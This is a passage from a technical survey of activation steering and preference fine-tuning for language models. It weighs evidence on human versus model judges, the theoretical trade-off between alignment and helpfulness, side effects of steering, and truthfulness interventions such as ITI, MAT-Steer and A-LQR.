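The standard error of RAHF's 20-point lead over DPO is 7.6 percentage points, so the true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35 points. The volunteers probably preferred RAHF, but by an uncertain margin. The two-model version of RAHF beat DPO 35 times and lost 22 times, with 43 ties, which could be chance. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent. If one volunteer judged all the comparisons between two models, the result also reflects that person's taste, and the paper does not report how often the volunteers agreed.

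Chance can't explain 88 wins to 1, but the PPO model was a weak opponent. On AlpacaEval it did far worse than a model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers:

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench (out of 10) | TruthfulQA (MC2) | ToxiGen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF, single model | 87.4% | 5.51 | 52.3% | 67.5% |
| RAHF, two models | 87.0% | 5.74 | 52.1% | 50.9% |
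| DPO | 83.7% | 5.68 | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 4.77 | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| PPO | 44.7% | 4.78 | 48.2% | 48.6% |

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The single-model version's lead over DPO is about 30 of the 805 prompts. GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where DPO scored 0.17 higher than the single-model version, but that gap is probably noise because there were only 80 conversations. On TruthfulQA, the single-model version led DPO by less than two points, and both scored well above the starting model's 42.7%.

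Judges can catch a decline in answer quality that benchmark scores miss. When Liu and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 5 to 10, the single-model version's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.4% to 67.5%, even though its average on six benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, rose slightly, from 57.3% to 57.7%.

### Was RAHF tested for harmlessness?

The volunteers judged only which response in each pair was "more helpful, truthful, and harmless". This leaves much to the rater's judgment, as the paper's sample screen shows. In it, a user who exercises and eats well asks why they have lost only three pounds. Response A suggests that they may not be eating enough or exercising enough. Response B says they may not be eating enough calories to create a calorie deficit, which is backwards, but then gives more specific advice. A volunteer has to weigh B's error against its detail, and harmlessness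 is barely relevant to the choice.

Liu and colleagues' only separate safety test was ToxiGen, which they used to measure whether a model could tell hateful sentences from harmless ones. The single-model version did best, but several others scored about as well as guessing would if the two kinds were equally common. Recognizing a hateful sentence is also different from refusing a dangerous request. The paper reports neither an attack success rate nor an over-refusal rate, so it doesn't show whether RAHF changed how often the model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

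### How far can model judges stand in for people?

A judge model can make mistakes and still rank two models correctly. Suppose it mislabels a share $e$ of good answers and the same share of bad ones. If a model's true share of good answers is $p$, the judge reports

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If a judge mislabels the same small fraction $e$ of good and bad answers from both models, the measured gap between the models is $1-2e$ times the true gap, and their order stays the same. With 7% errors, a true gap of 10 points looks like 8.6. Uneven errors are worse because they can make equally good models look different. If the judge wrongly approves 7% of one model's answers and makes no mistakes on the other's, the first model scores seven points too high.

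Li and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in TruthfulQA's automatic judge, which uses one fine-tuned GPT-3 model to rate truthfulness and another to rate informativeness. They hand-rated answers generated by LLaMA 7B with and without inference-time intervention, not knowing which were which. The automatic judge slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but did not seem to favour either version. These two errors partly cancel out in the true\*informative score.

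They attributed this to how little the intervention changed the style of the answers. The result may not hold for stronger steering, or for comparisons between a steered model and a fine-tuned one, whose answers can differ a lot in length and tone.

Siu and colleagues compared model judges with human annotators on two of the datasets in SteeringSafety, using 100 outputs from each. For harmful requests, where the judge decides whether the model complied, the judge and the annotators agreed on 96% of outputs (a kappa of 0.92). For factual questions, where the judge is given the correct answer, they agreed on 93% (0.86). Agreement was much higher than between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, probably because these tasks depend less on taste.

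The 100 outputs came from a project with more than 270 steering experiments, so the sample averaged fewer than one output per experiment. This sample can show that the judges are accurate overall, but not whether they are harsher on one steering method than another.

Siu and colleagues did no human check for social behaviours such as flattery, because they felt they lacked the context to judge consistently. They relied instead on the DarkBench paper, which reported an average kappa of 0.71 for the same judge, GPT-4o, but did not involve steering. They advise readers to treat these results as indicating trends only.

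Judges have more trouble when a wrong answer sounds good. Reward models are a kind of model judge. The largest one in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* chose correctly in 86% of a set of test comparisons, while humans averaged 75%. Its three most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work. The reward models strongly preferred a detailed reply that wrongly gave the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win) to an admission of not knowing. A judge with this weakness could penalize a steered model for becoming more honest about what it doesn't know.

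### Human studies of steered models

Few studies have asked people to judge steered models, and most of those are small. In the largest, *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026), 190 participants gave more than 7,000 ratings of text from a Llama 3 8B model steered toward six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated how intense the emotion was and how easy the text was to understand. Steering at a strength of about 0.15 usually made the emotion stronger and left the text easy to understand, though it had little effect on surprise.

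The model also rated how comprehensible its own text was. Its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.78 on average, but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99. The average supports the conclusion by Diallo and colleagues that automatic scores can be used in place of human ones, but where the correlation was lowest, the automatic score was nearly useless.

They also write that no earlier work on steering included a human evaluation. This overlooks Li and colleagues' blind check and *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which compared prompting, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and two forms of steering. Five of the paper's authors each made 200 choices about emotional expression and fluency, with no option to call a tie. Their choices broadly matched GPT-4o's but showed smaller margins between methods. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that people called more ties than GPT-4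 did when judging RAHF. Model judges may therefore exaggerate the difference between two methods even when they rank them correctly.

Three other papers from 2026 used people mainly to check a model judge:

- Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 outputs, without knowing which method had produced them. The human scores put the steering methods in the same order as the judge's.
- *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports a kappa of 0.62 between its judge and the majority of three reviewers, over 320 pairs.
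- *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge was 94% accurate, but used a single annotator as the standard. With one person, there is no way to tell how much other people would have disagreed.

In all five studies, people judged whether the text expressed a concept or emotion, and in some, whether it was fluent or relevant. They did not judge whether the steered answers were true or harmful. Xenos and colleagues also steered models toward truthfulness, but used two fine-tuned Llama 2 7B judges to score those answers.

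## Why would pushing a model toward one quality cost it another?

A steering vector for refusing dangerous requests changes the same activations that the model uses to answer a question about contract law. Whether accuracy suffers depends on how the change affects the right answer compared with the wrong ones. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory on this idea to predict how quickly behaviour improves, and how quickly helpfulness declines, as steering gets stronger.

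### The gain in alignment

Wolf and colleagues sort the possible answers to a prompt into aligned and misaligned ones, and define alignment as the difference between their probabilities:

$$B = P(\text{aligned}) - P(\text{misaligned})$$

If the aligned answer to a harmful request is a refusal, a model that refuses a quarter of the time has a $B$ of −0.5, and one that always refuses has a $B$ of 1.

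The theory treats an answer as a single token. In its last step, the model gives every token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Raising one score by 1 therefore multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7. Steering changes the scores by changing the final activation, and the theory makes two assumptions about that change:

- Its size is $\lambda r$, where $r$ is the steering strength and $\lambda$ is a constant.
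- It raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one, by at least $\Delta$ per unit of size.

The odds of an aligned answer then grow by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$. Wolf and colleagues express this as

$$B(r) \ge \tanh(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

where $B_0$ is the alignment before steering and $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The proof in their appendix gives $\Delta\lambda/2$ instead of $\Delta\lambda$, so the same guarantee takes twice the strength, but the curve has the same shape.

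When steering is weak, the guaranteed gain is about $\Delta\lambda(1 - B_0^2)\,r$, which is proportional to the steering strength. The factor $1 - B_0^2$ is 0.75 for a model that refuses a quarter of harmful requests, but only 0.08 for one that refuses 98% of them, so the theory guarantees a much smaller gain from weak steering when a chat model is already safe.

### The loss of helpfulness

Wolf and colleagues define helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the steering. They assume that the steering vector randomly raises or lowers the score of each likely answer to such a question, with no bias toward right or wrong answers.

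Random pushes do harm on average because a wrong answer gains more from a push up than it loses from an equal push down. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 90% and two wrong answers have 5% each. Steering adds 1 to the score of one wrong answer and subtracts 1 from the other. Their combined weight rises from 10 to 15.4 against the right answer's 90, so the right answer's probability falls to 85.4%. Halving the pushes cuts the loss to about a quarter, leaving the right answer at 88.9%.

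The general result is an upper limit on helpfulness:

$$H(r) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,\alpha(1-\varepsilon)\,(1 + c\,r^2)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability of the right answer before steering, and $c = \lambda^2\sigma^2\beta^2/2$ reflects how large the random pushes are. The theory covers only the $T$ most likely tokens, which together have probability $1-\varepsilon$. Steering pushes some wrong answers up relative to the right one and others down. Of these two groups, $\alpha$ is the share of the wrong answers' probability held by the one with less, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Earlier, $\alpha$ was the steering strength.

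This limit holds with probability $1 - 2/T$. It can fail when the right answer gets the largest or smallest push. With ten likely tokens it holds 80% of the time, and with four multiple-choice options only half the time. For an answer of $N$ tokens, the guaranteed probability is $1 - 2N/T$. With $T = 10$, this probability reaches zero at five tokens, so this version gives no guarantee for an answer as long as a paragraph.

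### Why the theory favours weak steering

The table uses illustrative values: $B_0 = -0.5$, $\Delta\lambda = 1$, $P_0 = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$.

| Steering strength | Alignment is at least | Helpfulness is at most, if α(1−ε) = 1 | Helpfulness is at most, if α(1−ε) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

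The third column starts from the model's true helpfulness, which makes it easy to see how the loss grows with steering strength. The first half unit of strength raises alignment by 0.45 and lowers helpfulness by 0.01. Going from 1 to 2 raises alignment by about the same amount but lowers helpfulness by 0.11. More generally, if steering at strength $r$ raises alignment by $ar$ and lowers helpfulness by $br^2$, the net benefit peaks at $r = a/2b$. This is always above zero, so some steering is better than none.

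However, $\alpha(1-\varepsilon)$ can't be more than 0.5, so the last column is the tightest bound the theorem can give. This bound starts above the true helpfulness of 0.90 and drops below it only when the steering strength passes 1.4. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that weak steering does any harm.

Better support for a quadratic loss comes from Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. They analysed a simplified model that has learned its training text perfectly, and did not assume random pushes. Near zero, steering raises its cross-entropy by

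$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V r^2$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly the vector changes the scores of likely tokens. There is no term in $r$ alone because the model starts at the lowest possible cross-entropy, and around a minimum the curve is flat. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then steered eleven real language models and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. It rose in both directions from zero, slowly at first, and levelled off at extreme strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

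### The Llama 2 experiments

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version, which had no safety training, toward refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and the chat version the opposite way. They measured behaviour on 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and helpfulness on MMLU questions about international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. They applied the same steering vectors in both tests.

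A strength of 2.5 reversed the sign of the behaviour score in all four cases. The probability of the correct MMLU answer was highest near zero and fell slowly at first, and the researchers described the drop at 2.5 as "not too great". Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, also peaked near zero. In the fitted curves, $c$ was about 0.05 to 0.22, so real helpfulness declined more slowly than in the table.

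The fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. The researchers fitted $\Delta\lambda$ values of 0.5 to 3 to the behaviour curves, but estimated only 0.1 to 0.4 directly from the models' activations. Those estimates also compared the average aligned token with the average misaligned one, while the theorem requires every aligned token to gain on every misaligned one.

Another explanation for the smooth curve for harmful requests is that it averages 100 requests. The model always wrote its most likely answer, so for each request it switched between complying and refusing at one particular strength. That strength varied between requests, so the average changed gradually.

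### Are side effects random?

Wolf and colleagues checked their randomness assumption by recording how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens on MMLU questions. Some tokens gained relative to the correct one and others lost, in a roughly bell-shaped pattern whose spread grew in proportion to the steering strength. This supports the assumption, but because they pooled many questions, the pattern could look much the same even if steering favoured the same kinds of words every time.

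Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for such regularities in 67 behaviours, including giving examples, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests. They made steering vectors for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the roughly 50 per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied each vector at five strengths, from negative to positive, on up to 96 prompts. A judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

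Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect, so steering a single behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In a small check, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

A single pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects in each model. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B toward more initiative also made it give more examples.

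Ong and colleagues could partly predict steering's side effects from the unsteered model. For the effects they expected to be largest, they forecast the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, while always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. A simpler forecast, based on how similar two steering vectors are, was right in 66% to 75%, so their method's lead on this measure could be chance. Their method was also worse at identifying the largest effects than a forecast based only on which behaviours change easily. All these results depend on the judge model, whose rankings agreed with a human rater's well enough to meet the researchers' own standard on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

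Side effects on behaviour are therefore not random. Ong and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, however, so their results test Wolf and colleagues' assumption only indirectly. A push toward longer answers might not make correct answers any more or less likely.

The study weakens the argument for weak steering, because most of the side effects it found grew roughly in proportion to the strength. Halving the strength would halve these side effects, but also the benefit. Weak steering improves the trade-off only when losses grow with the square of the strength. Ong and colleagues' main measure, the slope from negative to positive strengths, would miss a loss that is the same in both directions, so the two studies largely describe different losses.

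*Don't Lose Focus* traces some lost ability to shifts in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. It studies a form of steering that acts on attention. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, which could include the numbers in a maths problem.

Blocking most changes in attention preserved the model's abilities but nearly eliminated the steering effect. Blocking only the shifts of attention from important tokens to unimportant ones kept over 95% of the steering effect and cut the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven, so much of the loss from this kind of steering was avoidable.

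### Superposition

Superposition is one possible reason unrelated abilities interfere with each other. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features (concepts or properties it can detect) than its activations have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a model uses more directions than that, some must overlap, and moving an activation along one of these also moves it along others.

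Suppose a steering vector and another feature's direction both have length one, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Steering at strength $r$ changes that feature by $r\cos\theta$. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about 1/64 in size, so any one feature hardly changes. But if the model has 40,000 features, the squared changes add up to about $10r^2$, a total that grows with the square of the steering strength. Many tiny overlaps could produce the kind of noise that Wolf and colleagues assume.

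Real features are probably not spread out so evenly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that features form clusters, so moving in some directions disturbs many at once. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers estimated these directions from the model's activations on reference text and avoided them as far as possible when steering. At the same level of steering success, models steered this way were up to 20% more accurate on other tasks than models steered by plain vector addition. This is evidence that steering in some directions does more damage than in others, but the researchers did not test whether the model had more features than dimensions.

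Simple overlap also can't explain everything that Ong and colleagues found. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% did so in opposite ways. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap alone should make both effects go the same way, because the angle between two directions is the same whichever one a researcher steers along. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

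Some side effects may simply come from the examples used to build the vector. If a vector for thoroughness is built from thorough answers that also tend to contain more caveats, it will push toward caveats too, even in a model with plenty of room for every feature.

### Why fine-tuning has costs too

In principle, fine-tuning can avoid some of this interference. Steering changes a model's activations in one large step in a fixed direction. A small training step changes them in much the same way, but training takes many such steps and can use examples of several behaviours, so its total effect on other tasks need not be random. Wolf and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves helpfulness better than steering, but they did not test this.

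Large weight changes can damage a model in much the same way as large activation changes. In *Why Steering Works*, researchers trained LoRA add-ons and other weight updates for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, then multiplied them by a range of factors, as one would with a steering vector. The models' ability to give a valid answer was highest near a factor of zero and declined in both directions, as it did with steering vectors. According to the researchers, the activations leave the region that the model learned to handle in training, so later layers can no longer process them reliably.

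The formula for the decline fits the data closely, but it has at least six adjustable numbers, so the fit is weak support for the explanation. The experiment also measured ability by the combined probability of two prewritten answers, so a good answer in different words counts as a failure. And developers don't normally multiply a finished LoRA add-on by a large factor, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much ordinary fine-tuning reduces ability.

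A more familiar problem with fine-tuning is forgetting. Training on refusals adjusts the weights to make those refusals more likely. If nothing in the training data rewards good French translation, the model can get worse at it, because both tasks use many of the same weights.

Fine-tuning can also cause drift, in which the model's answers move away from the original model's even where nobody wanted a change. Drift is a particular problem in RLHF because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. A language model that drifts too far from them may produce bad answers that get high rewards.

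The usual safeguard in RLHF is a KL penalty, which subtracts a cost for drift from the reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The best possible result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the total to 100%. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one earns a reward that is higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$, the better answer's probability rises from 50% to 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to more than 99.99%, and the other answer practically disappears.

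Developers compute the penalty on the training prompts, so it gives little direct protection to abilities that those prompts never use. It also limits the changes developers want. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty for InstructGPT, the model earned much less reward and still didn't fully recover its reading comprehension. Mixing in the original training text worked better, because it kept training the model in abilities it would otherwise have lost.

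## Does steering for truth make a model less useful?

A model can make fewer false statements by saying less, so a rise in truthfulness can hide a loss of useful answers. Li and colleagues measured both truthfulness and usefulness in 2023, when they introduced inference-time intervention (ITI). Researchers who steer models toward truth still use much of the same procedure.

### How inference-time intervention works

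ITI starts from the idea that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. To look for it, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They gave LLaMA 7B 5,918 pairs of a TruthfulQA question and an answer, with each answer labelled true or false, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They then trained one probe per head:

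$$p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the head's output, $\theta$ is a direction that the probe learns, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is true. On pairs held back from training, many probes did no better than guessing. The best probe, for a head in layer 14, was right 83.3% of the time, but only about 32% of the answers LLaMA wrote itself were true. Li and colleagues took this gap as evidence that the model often contains information about the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that guessed would be right about half the time.

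The intervention has three steps:

1. Rank all 1,024 heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the top $K$.
2. For each of these heads, subtract the average output on false answers from the average on true ones. This gives a direction $d_h$, scaled to length one. Measure the standard deviation $s_h$ of the head's outputs along it.
3. While the model writes, shift the output of each chosen head by $\alpha$ standard deviations at every token:

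$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha\, s_h\, d_h$$

Steering along the probe's own direction $\theta$, which separates true from false answers best, raised the true\*informative score only from 30.5% to 34.8%, while steering along the difference between averages raised it to 42.3%. A direction that detects truth well is therefore not always good for producing it. Random directions did almost nothing even at a strength of 20, with a score of 31.2% and a KL divergence of 0.02, so steering strength alone does not explain the benefit or the disturbance.

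### Why the score rises and then falls

Li and colleagues tried many values of $K$ and $\alpha$ on 81 questions, a tenth of the total. As steering got stronger, the true\*informative score rose and then fell. Stronger steering made the answers more truthful, but it also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. The score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so it peaks where a little more steering raises truthfulness by the same proportion as it lowers informativeness. For example, if truthfulness rises from 50% to 55% while informativeness falls from 90% to 82%, the score stays at about 45%.

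The chosen setting shifts 48 attention heads by 15 standard deviations each. This is far outside a head's normal range, but it affects fewer than 5% of the heads.

The prompt made it easy for the model to evade questions. It instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, and included an example of that reply to a question about the square root of a banana. A different prompt might have moved the peak. All the methods below started from the same prompt, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them.

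### Steering, fine-tuning and prompting on LLaMA 7B

The main comparison gave each method 5% of TruthfulQA, or about 41 questions. Fine-tuning updated all the model's weights, while few-shot prompting put sample questions and answers in the prompt. Li and colleagues don't report informativeness separately here, so the third column gives an estimate, calculated by dividing the true\*informative score by the truthfulness score.

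| Version of LLaMA 7B | True | Informative (calculated) | True\*informative | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 47.1% | 77% | 36.1% | 0.01 |
| Steered | 49.1% | 89% | 43.5% | 0.40 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 100% | 49.5% | – |
| Few-shot prompting and steering | 53.5% | 96% | 51.4% | – |

Fine-tuning and steering made the model about equally truthful, but the fine-tuned model gave uninformative answers to 23% of the questions, compared with 11% for the steered model. However, steering changed the model forty times as much as fine-tuning did, as measured by KL divergence.

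The two results are compatible because informativeness is measured on answers to TruthfulQA questions, while KL divergence is measured on web text, which the fine-tuned model had also trained on. That model could therefore learn to answer questions cautiously without changing its predictions on web text. ITI shifts the same attention heads by the same amount whatever the text is about, and the model's perplexity on web pages rose from about 9 to 12. Steering therefore did less harm on the questions it was meant for and probably more elsewhere, though neither result shows whether the steered model would write a worse letter or program.

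Steering's lead over fine-tuning is also less certain than it looks in the table. The lead was 7.4 points, averaged over three runs. In a similar experiment with five runs, the true\*informative score for ITI had a standard deviation of about 5 points, if the paper's appendix gives it as a fraction, as it appears to. Fine-tuning also had only 41 questions for training seven billion weights, which is very few.

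Few-shot prompting did better than either method, with almost no loss of informativeness. Adding steering to few-shot prompting raised the score by only another 1.9 points, so steering this model would have helped little when the prompt had room for examples.

The gains were larger for Alpaca and Vicuna, two models that other groups had fine-tuned from LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. The researchers used half of TruthfulQA to find the directions and tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its true\*informative score rose less, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the true\*informative score by truthfulness, as before, shows that Vicuna's informativeness fell from 93% to 84%. Had it stayed at 93%, the true\*informative score would have reached 82%. Alpaca's truthfulness rose by a similar amount, from 32.7% to 66.6%, but its informativeness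 fell only from 99% to 98%.

Some answers count as true but aren't very useful. On 22 questions about superstitions, steering changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. The original model's answer about smashing a mirror was that it brings seven years of bad luck, and the steered model's was that the mirror breaks into pieces. But the answers scored as true also included one about people born in the Year of the Snake that stopped before naming a trait, and a warning that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg. Of 17 answers about weather, 10 stayed false. For example, the answer to where it never stops raining changed from the rain forest to the desert. Steering toward truth probably can't help much when the model has no right answer to draw on.

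### Does the benefit extend beyond TruthfulQA?

Li and colleagues also ran LLaMA 7B on three other tests, using the steering directions and settings they had found on TruthfulQA. Two of these were Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and TriviaQA, which consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts. For both, GPT-4 wrote a plausible false answer to each question, and LLaMA scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

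| Test | Original | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

All three scores rose, which is fair evidence that steering did not damage the model's knowledge. The gain on Natural Questions is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score 50%. All three tests are multiple-choice, so they might not detect the loss of usefulness that appeared on TruthfulQA.

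Steering directions meant to capture truth may also capture style. Namjoo and colleagues trained a probe-like classifier on Llama 3.2 3B's internal representations of TruthfulQA answers. It picked the true answer in 63.4% of new factual pairs written in a natural style. When the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones, it was right only 26.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers didn't steer any model, but a steering vector that captured the same style cues could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making its ordinary answers more truthful.

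### Balancing truth with other qualities

Developers who want truthful answers usually want unbiased and inoffensive ones too, and vectors for several qualities can interfere with one another. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, tried to avoid this with a method called MAT-Steer. It replaces the fixed push with one that varies from token to token. For each token in the prompt, it changes the activation $a$ at one layer to

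$$a' = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\,v_t \qquad\text{with}\qquad G_t(a) = \text{sigmoid}(w_t\cdot a + b_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the steering vector for quality $t$ and the gate $G_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the vector to add. The method learns the vectors and gates together. Training moves the activations of bad answers toward those of good ones, and penalties encourage three things: gates that stay nearly closed on good answers, few open gates on bad ones, and vectors at right angles to each other. Finally, the method rescales each activation to its original length.

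Nguyen and colleagues trained it on truthfulness, toxicity and bias at once and compared it with two kinds of LoRA fine-tuning on the same data. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where BBQ is a test of social bias:

| Method | TruthfulQA (MC2) | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.0% | 55.5% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
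| ITI | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| DPO and MAT-Steer | 63.5% | 63.1% | 64.6% |

MAT-Steer did best of the single methods, and it still scored 60.1% on TruthfulQA with a tenth of the training data. Combining it with DPO worked better than either alone, so developers can use both steering and fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned models may have been undertrained. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.000005, well below the usual range for supervised fine-tuning with LoRA.

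These scores don't show what the gain in truthfulness cost, because all three tests are multiple choice. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method doesn't degrade the model's general abilities, but their support for this is thin:

- On written TruthfulQA answers, they measured whether the wording was closer to the true or the false reference answers. MAT-Steer scored 46.0% and supervised fine-tuning 43.8%, a gap that could be chance with about 400 questions. They give no score for the original model, so a decline would not show.
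- GPT-4 preferred MAT-Steer's answers to those of supervised fine-tuning in 60% of comparisons and to those of DPO in 63%. For this test they had trained MAT-Steer on helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities of writing. It doesn't show how helpful the model was when they steered it toward truth.
- On FaithEval, which puts false statements in a passage and asks about them, MAT-Steer scored 56.9% and supervised fine-tuning 52.4%. It's hard to say what this means, because some of the paper's examples treat the real-world answer as correct and one treats the passage's false answer as correct.

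Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later tried to repeat the comparison in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, but could not fully reproduce MAT-Steer's data split or adapt its code. Their unsteered model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 89.0% on ToxiGen, far above the starting scores in the table. Some of the difference may come from the choice of model, but the starting scores in MAT-Steer's paper are also low for a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

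When Ogasawara and colleagues simply added the vectors for all three qualities, the TruthfulQA score fell from 63.0% to 43.5%. Limiting each vector to the range of strengths where it worked best brought the score back only to 54.0%. It rose to 84.0% when they stopped adding a fixed amount and instead set each activation's position along the vector:

$$x' = x + \big(u\cdot(\bar a - x)\big)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the vector scaled to length one and $\bar a$ is the average activation for the desired quality. An activation that is already in the right place doesn't move. This suggests that plain steering had pushed activations too far when they needed little or no change. The researchers didn't test whether the model lost any other ability.

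### Newer models

ITI has been much less effective on newer models than it was on Alpaca. In *FineSteer*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 45.5% to 50.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct but lowered it from 48.4% to 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. Their method, which builds a different vector for each question, reached 62.4% for Llama and 54.3% for Qwen. They didn't score informativeness, and they tested general abilities only with vectors for resisting jailbreaks.

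Two other papers report more truthfulness with little loss of usefulness for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) finds higher true\*informative scores and nearly unchanged results on a short set of general benchmarks. It uses only 81 TruthfulQA questions, some of them to make the steering vectors. If half were left for testing, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into weight edits, measures truthfulness only by whether the model prefers a true answer to a false one.

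*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) provides the most informative recent test, because it reports truthfulness, informativeness and MMLU scores for the same steered models. Its method, A-LQR, measures at each layer how far the activation is from a target along the truth direction. It then sets the size of the push based on that distance and an estimate of how the push will carry through later layers. The table also includes activation addition, which adds a fixed vector as CAA does.

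| Model | Method | True | Informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.4% | 97.4% | 64.7% |
| | ITI | 59.1% | 90.1% | 67.2% |
| | Activation addition | 65.3% | 90.8% | 46.6% |
| | A-LQR | 65.8% | 96.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 55.2% | 96.4% | 78.8% |
| | ITI | 59.1% | 96.5% | 79.0% |
| | Activation addition | 62.0% | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| | A-LQR | 80.8% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
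| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 57.0% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| | ITI | 55.9% | 95.2% | 83.0% |
| | A-LQR | 86.8% | 97.6% | 75.4% |

ITI left MMLU scores intact in all three models but did little to improve truthfulness in the two Qwen models. Activation addition lowered MMLU scores by about 18 points in both models tested with it. A-LQR greatly improved truthfulness and kept the answers informative, but the two Qwen models lost about 7 points each on MMLU. A drop of that size is concerning, and it shows that informativeness is too narrow a measure of usefulness, since Qwen2.5-32B became slightly more informative on TruthfulQA while getting worse at academic questions.

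In the same table, two rival methods have the same truthfulness scores for Gemma 2 2B as for Llama 3 8B, to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The results for A-LQR and ITI don't have this problem.

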